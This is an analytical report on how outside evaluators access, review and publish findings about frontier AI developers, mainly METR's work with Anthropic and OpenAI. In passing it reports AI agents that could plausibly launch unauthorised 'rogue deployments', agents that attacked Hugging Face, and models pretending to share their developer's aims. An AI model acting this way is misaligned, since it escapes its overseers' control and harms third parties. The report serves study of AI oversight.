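Trade secrets could leak through the model itself or through embedded evaluators who later work with a rival. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators as they work and banning evaluators from being embedded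 at two developers at the same time. Having employees watch evaluators would be hard to reconcile with METR's proposal, made the same month, that evaluators should be able to interview staff in private.

Charnock and colleagues recommend many of the less intrusive protections used in other industries. A developer can let evaluators examine a model's internals through a controlled interface without handing over the model. It can issue accounts that expire automatically, log every file an evaluator opens and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on its own premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, under a stricter non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share directly, although the auditor would then need a way to check the summary.

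Technical tools could eventually let evaluators and developers keep their secrets from each other. One is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can process data without revealing it to the people operating the machine. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become easier to run and more efficient for large computations. Secure enclaves, for instance, require everyone involved to be online at the same time. In 2026, Brundage's organisation AVERI ran a pilot with Google in which Google could not see the test prompts. This protection matters to evaluators because a developer that knows the prompts can train its model to handle them.

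These measures work less well when the trade secret is also the evidence of risk. For example, Anthropic treats information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, but an evaluator needs it to judge how quickly the company's models are improving. The evaluator may see the figures but be unable to show readers why it reached its conclusion.

Security is a separate concern. A malicious evaluator could use a model that does not refuse requests to help carry out a cyberattack. Attackers may also target the evaluator, as they did in two incidents that METR (2026) considered near misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the organization's evaluation platform limits the damage from any one account by letting researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see.

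Biology raises a further problem because an accurate finding can be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) proposes dividing the results of biological safety tests into those that can be public, those for trusted experts only and those that should stay private. Under this proposal, information should reach a wider group only when there is high confidence that it won't help someone cause harm or draw attention to a dangerous idea. That danger is a good reason to restrict what an evaluator publishes but a weaker reason to restrict what it sees, since a vetted biosecurity specialist is the kind of trusted expert the Forum has in mind.

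Access also takes the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using shared standards so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail. Once the arrangements are in place, the demands on staff may be manageable. METR held only about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff in eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also spent time preparing data and deciding what to redact, which may well have taken longer than the interviews.

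Finally, developers fear that an outsider will get something wrong and publish it. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models work. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the two sides should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that evaluators should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions.

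That can work in practice. After Anthropic commented on their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology, but did not change any conclusions. A developer that worries about mistakes should also be wary of giving too little access because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, evaluators with more time and context are less likely to overstate a model's dangerous capabilities.

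### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic set out its approach in *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15, 2026, a month after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring evaluators inside the company. Anthropic said it could not make all its safety information public but wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

Anthropic thinks evaluators need four things for this work. They need the expertise to recognise when a test has gone wrong, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. They need independence, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. They also need access to the model's training and safeguards as well as the model itself, and the freedom to publish what they find.

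In practice, Anthropic gives these freedoms in stages. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | What the evaluator gets | Who decides on publication | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can publicly challenge | No evaluator named in CNA's report |
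| Third | Access similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

A newcomer might expect to review a developer's risk reports before being considered for more access. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and in October it was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights after that review. METR also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before METR reached the top tier.

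A new evaluator would therefore do well to start with a single chapter or topic and treat that first review as a trial. But Anthropic both approves the first review and decides whether to promote the reviewer, so an evaluator with a critical finding has to deliver it when it has the most to gain from being agreeable. To protect itself, the evaluator could ask Anthropic in advance to state in writing what it will consider when deciding on a promotion.

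Faculty, which now belongs to the consultancy Accenture, is hard to place in the table. When Anthropic announced their partnership in September, it presented Faculty as part of its plan to embed evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also said that many details were undecided and that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see. In October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

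### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

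Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the evaluation requires them. Binding agreements cover the team's work, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team is doing. This protects Anthropic but prevents the team from asking most of its colleagues to check its reasoning.

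METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

The first major result of METR's deeper access came on November 5. METR had been working at Anthropic since August 12, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration,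 perhaps 80%.

An outsider using only public information could not have made this estimate with the same confidence, but readers have limited ways to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers advance faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what was left out.

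The terms of that assessment also differ from those Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than a few narrow categories. The work began in August, so the two sides may have agreed on these terms before the new arrangement. Whatever the reason, a new evaluator should rely on the wording of its own contract, not on a developer's public description of its policy.

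Deep access did not settle every question for METR either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

OpenAI has moved more slowly in public. In September it promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, but *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* (Tom's Hardware, October 19) reported that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan. Its "deep access" agreements with METR and three other organisations followed in November.

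### The case for and against embedding

Apollo Research argues that testing only the final model misses problems that arise earlier. A company may use a model for its own coding and research for months before customers see it. During that time, the model could damage the company's systems, or someone could steal it. A developer might also notice bad behaviour during training and remove the visible signs without fixing the cause. An evaluator that receives only the finished version would have no record of the original behaviour and no reason to look for it. METR similarly argued in January 2025 that testing models before public release was not an adequate way to manage their risks.

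There is now some evidence that internal use poses its own risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents inside their companies. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without the company's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could make these deployments very hard to shut down, but it expected that to change as models improved.

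Embedded evaluators are better placed to notice such problems. Anthropic says they can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. They can also check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. For this kind of work, spending months at the company may be more useful than having deeper technical access for a week.

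Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that a small team can do all this. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He welcomed the arrangement but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design its own tests. He said some things would go unreviewed. In his experience of auditing large organisations' security, two auditors find real problems only in the areas they have time to reach.

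Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He called the METR arrangement a pilot and said the real test was whether Anthropic would add embedded staff as its models became more capable.

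METR's November assessment supports part of his argument. The equivalent of two and a half people spent eleven weeks mainly on one question, and the answer was still very uncertain. At that pace, six people could study about ten questions a year, which would still leave much of the company's work unexamined. But a small team can do useful work if it chooses an important question and tells readers what it did not examine. Customers or politicians may still hear that evaluators are working inside Anthropic and wrongly assume they have checked everything.

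Embedding may also make it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who comes in, and people who share an office with a company's staff for months may gradually adopt their view of which risks are acceptable. Rotating the team, as bank regulators do, would make this less likely, though each new member would have to learn the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing jobs. Otherwise an evaluator might hesitate to criticise a company that could soon hire them.

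Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Embedded work is especially hard to repeat because another group would need the same access to the same data. A second evaluator inside the company could check the work if it operated separately from the first.

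A small evaluator could also spread its staff across several developers for a shorter time, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR said the four companies gave it more direct access to non-public information than in earlier outside evaluations, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. An evaluator learns less about each company from shorter visits, but can compare how different developers handle the same risk.

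## Deference: letting the developer review, redact and withdraw

Developers that give an evaluator access usually want a say in what it publishes. Reuters saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies typically put similar clauses in their contracts with other firms. These clauses matter more in AI evaluation because the confidential information may be evidence that a model is dangerous.

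An evaluator that defers to a developer can give up very little or almost everything. The table starts with the mildest concession.

| Concession | What the developer gains | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Time to prepare a reply | Little, apart from a few days' delay |
| Comment on a draft | A chance to correct mistakes and argue for kinder wording | Certainty about whose judgement the emphasis and tone reflect |
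| Redaction | Protection for trade secrets and security details | Evidence they could have used to check the conclusions |
| Approval of the text | The power to delay or stop the whole report | Any assurance that unwelcome findings will come out |
| Silent withdrawal | A way out that nobody hears about | The knowledge that an assessment ever began |

Giving the developer advance notice of a report is harmless if the evaluator has already fixed the publication date. The developer's comments can also be useful, because it is the reader most likely to notice an error such as the wrong date for a safeguard. But companies also object to accurate wording they dislike, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften it. The evaluator can limit the damage by publishing a short account of what it changed and why.

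Redaction does more harm when readers don't know about it. In the summer of 2026, for example, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring systems. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. They said they expected later evaluations to be more transparent.

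METR had better terms for its November assessment of Anthropic's progress. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, and that METR acknowledged it had not achieved transparency about the evidence.

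Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

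This is a plausible reason for withholding a training method, but it could also justify withholding almost any informative evidence about acceleration. The company that decides what to withhold also profits from keeping it secret. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress within weeks, but Anthropic will choose what to reveal there too. A second evaluator with the same access could at least tell readers whether it thought each redaction was necessary.

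The right to approve a review gives the developer control over its conclusions as well as its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it did neither, and the conclusions stayed the same. That is reassuring about this review but weaker evidence about veto rights in general, because outsiders would probably never hear about a review that a company blocked.

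The public can still learn that a developer blocked a report if the evaluator is free to say so, but not if the developer can withdraw silently. An evaluator can allow silent withdrawal without making every lesser concession. For its Frontier Risk Report in early 2026, METR let companies withdraw silently but refused to give them approval over the text.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

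This process produced evidence that an outsider could not have obtained. According to METR's *Progress Report*, a summary of its work for donors, information about the models' architecture ruled out the possibility that any of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This was part of METR's case that monitoring the written reasoning was likely to work. Companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their AI agents had misbehaved.

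In return, METR made several concessions, described in a footnote to the executive summary. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. It did not mention the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

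The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date. METR told them this was a notice, not a request for approval. METR still made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

Some of METR's concessions were not in any contract. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected its decisions during the project. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, so readers would have learned little about which company was most careful.

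METR also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Dropping a weak and minor claim is normally good editing, but the effect here depends on whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard. If it did, readers lost very little. If it was stricter with the unflattering ones, the report would make the companies look somewhat better than the evidence justified, even if every remaining sentence was true.

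METR said it stood by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations. It argued that the terms were a meaningful improvement, because companies had previously required it to submit certain reports for review and approval. But it wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

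The defence is convincing for the report's main conclusion, because no company would have wanted to publicise that its AI agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment. The concessions more likely affected smaller matters, such as which examples appeared and how bad any one company looked.

Readers who see only a summary of the findings may also miss the concessions. In its summary for donors, METR called the report "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date" and did not mention the exit option. A new evaluator could avoid this by putting its most important concessions next to its main findings in every summary.

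One commenter on the report singled out that footnote, writing, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true of METR in early 2026, and it is even more true of an evaluator that no developer has worked with.

### What silent withdrawal hides

Letting companies withdraw silently can distort the published results. Suppose an evaluator assesses 100 companies and correctly identifies the 30 that have a serious problem, with no false alarms. After seeing their private results, half of those 30 withdraw, while the other 70 stay. The published results would then show a serious problem at 15 of 85 companies, or about 18%, although the rate among all the companies assessed was 30%.

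The evaluator then publishes 85 assessments, of which 15 show a serious problem, so a reader would put the rate at about 18% when the true rate is 30%. If 24 of the 30 withdrew, only 6 of the 76 published assessments would show a problem, and the apparent rate would fall to about 8%. Every published assessment could be completely accurate, so checking them more carefully would not reveal the error.

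If the evaluator names the companies that withdrew, the reader can again count all 100. The evaluator's published findings show that at least 15 have a serious problem. If all 15 that withdrew have one too, the total is 30. The true rate is therefore between 15% and 30%, and the reader has some reason to suspect that it is near the top of that range.

Some companies will also withdraw for innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff. If 7 of the 70 sound companies left as well, they would come under unfair suspicion. The evaluator would have to name 22 companies, and the possible range would widen to between 15% and 37%. Letting each company publish its reason alongside its name would help, though a company with something to hide could also give an innocent reason.

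Naming the companies that withdraw would also probably lead more of those with problems to stay, because they have less to gain from leaving if customers will hear about it. Others might refuse to take part at all. An evaluator could respond by publishing the list of companies it invited, but a newcomer that did so would annoy the developers it hoped to work with. It could instead publish only the number of withdrawals. This would give readers the same range for the whole group, although there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess who had left.

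METR's pilot was too small to calculate a meaningful percentage, and the list of four participants doesn't show whether a fifth company started and then left. The option to withdraw may have mattered even if no company used it, because until a company had approved the use of its information, METR knew that pressing too hard over a redaction could make the company withdraw.

### The Hugging Face investigation

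An incident investigation puts more pressure on both sides than a routine assessment, because the company already has something embarrassing to explain. After agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI agreed on July 29 to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and limits.

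METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had previously proposed for such investigations. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. METR concluded that it had, partly because many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way. The question was reasonable and the answer useful, but it would also shift some attention from the model to the test.

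The investigators could not examine other questions that were at least as important, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. Readers therefore could not learn from the report whether OpenAI had been careless. An evaluator can defer a great deal to a company by accepting a narrow scope, even if the company never edits the report.

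OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. During that visit and a second one in early August, they worked from about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents did), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked how OpenAI had put the data together and noted that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back for a third visit on August 15 and 16 and gave them a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. In total, they spent six days there and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts.

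METR said that both extra visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to significantly revise the report. For instance, the investigators first thought that a recurring word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. A report published after two days would have relied on a much smaller sample chosen by the company under investigation. The investigators got the better data by noting the gaps in their data in the drafts they gave OpenAI, which any newcomer can do without a strong contract.

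OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It removed some figures and details of how the main model had been trained and used. It also limited the report to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked every paraphrase with curly brackets. Readers could see which passages were paraphrased but not the original wording, which can matter when judging what an agent intended.

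OpenAI also commented on the draft. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers cannot judge how much the tone changed without seeing the earlier draft. The investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the report. OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report on the incident, but the investigators did not see that report before publication and did not check it.

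The investigators acknowledged with unusual frankness that they worried a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked. An evaluator with no fear of losing its own access could have the same worry, because the worry is about how other developers will respond to future incidents. Stronger contracts would not remove it as long as developers can choose whether to have an investigation.

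Some critics blamed OpenAI, not METR. They thought the company had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes without needing an airline's invitation.

### The October 2026 dispute over publication

By the autumn, developers had promised evaluators more freedom than this. According to Reuters, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September that outside evaluators should be free to report their main results "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

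Reuters reported on October 13, however, that in private negotiations both companies had been seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed beyond that point by October 8.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so it may have described some of them. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. It defended its right to approve reports by new evaluators, who it said would still be learning how its models operate and building a working relationship with the company.

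The first part of that reason has some merit, since an evaluator that has never seen a company's internal systems could easily misread a chart or confuse two versions of a model. But a right to comment would deal with most such mistakes. A right of approval also lets Anthropic hold back a correct report, and it applies to the evaluators with the least experience of standing up to a developer. A newcomer that accepts these terms could ask for a deadline after which it may publish if Anthropic has not replied. It could also ask for permission to say that it carried out a review, even if Anthropic blocks the text.

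OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It described its standard practice as redacting confidential information and letting evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms were stricter for that summer's exercise on its monitoring systems, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI may have changed its approach since then, or may have treated a security test as a special case. Even under the more generous terms, a contract should specify who decides which redactions count as major.

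Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings, although evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers still need its approval to publish. The talks had begun to change before the report, so the publicity can't have been the only cause. Anthropic's public promise had probably also strengthened METR's position, because the company now needed a credible evaluator to accept its terms and few organisations had METR's experience. More than 200 researchers had also signed an open letter calling for independent control of findings. A new evaluator benefits somewhat from that pressure, but Anthropic can do without a new evaluator more easily than it could do without METR.

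Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI and the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. She said that without agreed standards, developers could use their control over access to influence what evaluators report. That autumn's events fit her account, since the terms depended on how well Anthropic already knew each evaluator.

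### The charge that evaluators provide publicity

The harshest critics think deference has turned evaluators into publicity for the companies they test. A developer can point to its outside evaluators as proof that it is behaving responsibly while deciding what they see, when they see it and what they may disclose. Some evaluators list developers as partners on their websites, and staff move between evaluators and developers. One critic reports that unnamed insiders said they could not criticise the companies publicly without losing access to the models. Outsiders cannot check this, but METR's own account of the claims it dropped makes a milder version believable.

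These critics, some of whom want governments to ban superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), also object to testing models for danger one at a time. They argue that a company building something that might kill everyone should have to prove it is safe, whereas with evaluations, development continues unless someone outside the company can show that a particular model is dangerous. Even an honest evaluator could therefore help the company by making this arrangement look normal. It could also absorb money and talent that might otherwise go into campaigning for laws.

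Evaluators can credibly reject the claim that they simply provide publicity. METR publicly challenged Anthropic's account of the risks of automated research in May and November 2026, the second time while Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. However, the public sees only the disagreements that remain after a company's review. Even the November review gave Anthropic something reassuring to quote, because METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low.

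Critics also say they know of no model that a developer has blocked or delayed because of an outside evaluation. Evaluators can reply that their work leads to smaller improvements. After the exercise on its monitoring systems, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though CNA notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Such fixes make a system safer, but they don't show that an evaluator could stop a release the company wanted.

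Defenders of evaluation reject the criticism that it distracts from regulation. They think voluntary work now could make stricter rules possible later, because legislators find it easier to require an existing test than to invent one. They also say that experts in this field are scarce, so some staff will inevitably move between evaluators and developers. They would rather judge evaluators by their conduct than by their connections. That standard is fair, but outsiders can apply it only if evaluators disclose what they agreed to leave out.

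The critics' argument about reassurance is harder to answer, because it applies even when an evaluator has made no concessions. If an evaluator accurately reports that today's models cannot cause a catastrophe, people may worry less about next year's. METR's Frontier Risk Report included a warning about future models, but a company quoting the report can leave the warning out. An evaluator could ask for a contract term requiring the developer to link to the full report, including the terms of access, whenever it cites the findings. The developer could do this easily, and if it refused, the evaluator would learn something about how the company planned to use its name.

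## Non-competition: not becoming a rival or serving one

Even after redacting an evaluator's report, a developer may worry that the evaluator's staff might use what they learned to build a rival product or pass useful details to another company. Evaluators can ease these worries by promising not to build competing models or products and not to share knowledge between developers. Some also avoid ranking developers, so that no company can use their work to attack another. Evaluators can also avoid crowding out other evaluators, which keeps second opinions available, though this benefits the public more than developers.

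### Building competing models or products

Developers sell access to their models to almost anyone, including potential rivals, so their terms of service limit how customers may use the models. Without such limits, a competitor could train its own model on a leading model's answers to a huge number of questions. This is called distillation, and it is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. A competitor could also use the model's coding tools to build its own product faster.

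Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 under terms that forbid other companies from using Claude to build competing products. According to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, which relayed reports by Wired and TechCrunch, OpenAI had been using Claude with internal tools to compare it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. An Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI said its use was normal in the industry and that it was disappointed, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's platform.

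Even then, Anthropic said OpenAI could keep using Claude for evaluation and safety work. An independent evaluator with no model of its own has a stronger claim to that exception than a direct competitor. But evaluation and product development can be hard to separate. When OpenAI compares the two companies' models on coding, it learns how capable Claude is and where its own product needs to improve. An evaluator that gives several developers detailed results could help one of them catch up in the same way. Before testing, it should ask each developer to confirm in writing that the work is allowed and which uses of the results would count as competing.

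Evaluators also have their own products. Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, and Apollo Research promotes a product called Watcher on its website, alongside its work on monitoring. Neither competes with Claude or ChatGPT, but developers build monitoring tools too. In a pilot announced in November 2026, OpenAI will give Apollo access to monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

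An evaluator that sells monitoring software could copy ideas from the systems it inspects. It would also benefit commercially from finding that a developer's own monitoring was weak. Keeping product staff away from evaluations would help with both problems, but a company of ten people may be too small to do this.

### When tests and testers help build AI

A typical test for an AI agent consists of a task, a simulated environment and a program that scores the result. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training models, uses the same parts. The model attempts the task many times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A developer that receives the complete test can therefore use it to teach the model the skill the evaluator wanted to measure.

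Scale AI, which mainly supplies training data, presented this kind of help as a benefit when it announced a testing agreement with the US government in February 2025. It said developers could use what they learned about their models' capabilities to "improve performance before deployment". The tests were expected to cover subjects such as maths, reasoning and coding, where most customers would welcome an improvement. But if a test measures how well a model can attack computer networks, training on it could make the model more dangerous. Training on a test for deception could teach the model to pass that test while still deceiving people elsewhere.

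An evaluator can keep its tasks private and use the contract to ban training on them. However, a developer needs some examples to fix a problem. The evaluator could share a few and keep back similar ones to check whether the fix works more generally.

Contracts have less control over the skills people take to their next job. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett measured and forecast AI progress at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks. In April 2025, they launched Mechanize, a company that tries to speed up that progress. It builds simulated workplaces that developers can use to train AI agents, with the aim of automating as much work as possible.

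Their move is not evidence that they took confidential material with them, and people who are good at designing tasks can use that skill in many jobs. But a developer could reasonably ask an evaluator what its staff may do after they leave, as well as what the organisation itself promises.

One answer is a cooling-off period, during which a former evaluator cannot take certain jobs. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) cover cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures. A long period gives a developer's secrets time to go out of date, but it makes evaluation work less attractive, and someone may have to pay former evaluators while they wait. A newcomer could ask for the restriction to apply only to staff who saw the most sensitive material and to end once that material is public.

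### Carrying knowledge between developers

An embedded evaluator may learn how a developer trains its models, how much computing power it has and what it plans to release. The evaluator can reveal this information without ever copying a document. For example, if the evaluator asks a second developer why it hasn't tried a particular training method, the second developer's engineers may guess that a rival has found the method useful.

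Reuters reported that a ban on evaluators being embedded at two developers at once was under discussion in October 2026. Compliance would be easy to check, and the ban would apply while an evaluator's knowledge was most up to date. But it wouldn't stop an evaluator from moving to a rival as soon as the first job ended.

How much a non-competition rule restricts an evaluator depends on whether it covers individuals or whole organisations. METR already had six people embedded at Anthropic when OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, so METR evidently did not have to choose between the two companies. A large evaluator can give each developer a separate team and keep the teams' files separate. METR's embedded team at Anthropic already keeps its work from colleagues on other Anthropic projects. But an evaluator with five employees may have only one person who understands a given subject,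 so even a rule about individuals would in practice limit the whole organisation to one developer.

Working with developers one at a time would be slow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. If a small evaluator did jobs of that length and had to wait two months between them, it could visit only two developers a year. By the time it finished at the second, the first would probably have newer models and different safeguards, so the evaluator could not easily tell whether a difference in its findings came from the companies or from the time between visits.

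An evaluator that sees only one company may also judge that company less well. If it finds a gap in the company's monitoring of AI agents, it will not know whether other developers have closed the same gap. Over time, it may treat the company's habits as normal, which is one way capture (a gradual shift towards the company's interests) can begin.

Evaluators should share some of what they learn at one developer with others. If an evaluator finds a way around one company's monitoring, the same method may well work at other companies, and they need a warning. A researcher who had employee-level access to Anthropic while working elsewhere also thought that more safety research at outside organisations could keep developers from duplicating each other's work.

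A newcomer could therefore propose limits on information instead of a ban on people. The contract could list what must stay secret, such as model architecture, training methods and release plans. It could also let the evaluator warn other developers about a safety flaw in general terms, after the developer whose model was tested has had time to fix it. That developer would have to trust the evaluator to apply these limits properly, so it might still prefer the cruder ban if it does not know the evaluator.

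Developers can also screen individual evaluators. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can check for security problems, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. OpenAI also supplies the devices the team uses on site, which should make it harder to take files away by accident.

The Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI's power to approve team members. A developer can reasonably check whether someone also works for a rival, but it could use the same power to keep out a well-known critic. An evaluator could ask for a written reason for each rejection and for the right to publish the number of rejections.

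### When someone buys the evaluator

An evaluator can keep all its promises until a developer, or one of a developer's competitors, buys it. In a case unrelated to evaluation, Anthropic showed how sensitive developers are to ownership when it cut off Claude access for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was rumoured to be buying. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Cognition eventually bought Windsurf instead.

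Scale AI became a clearer warning for evaluators. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, chose it as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that developers would be able to test a model once and then choose whether to share the results with government institutes around the world. Scale's announcement called the organisations doing the technical testing "independent entities".

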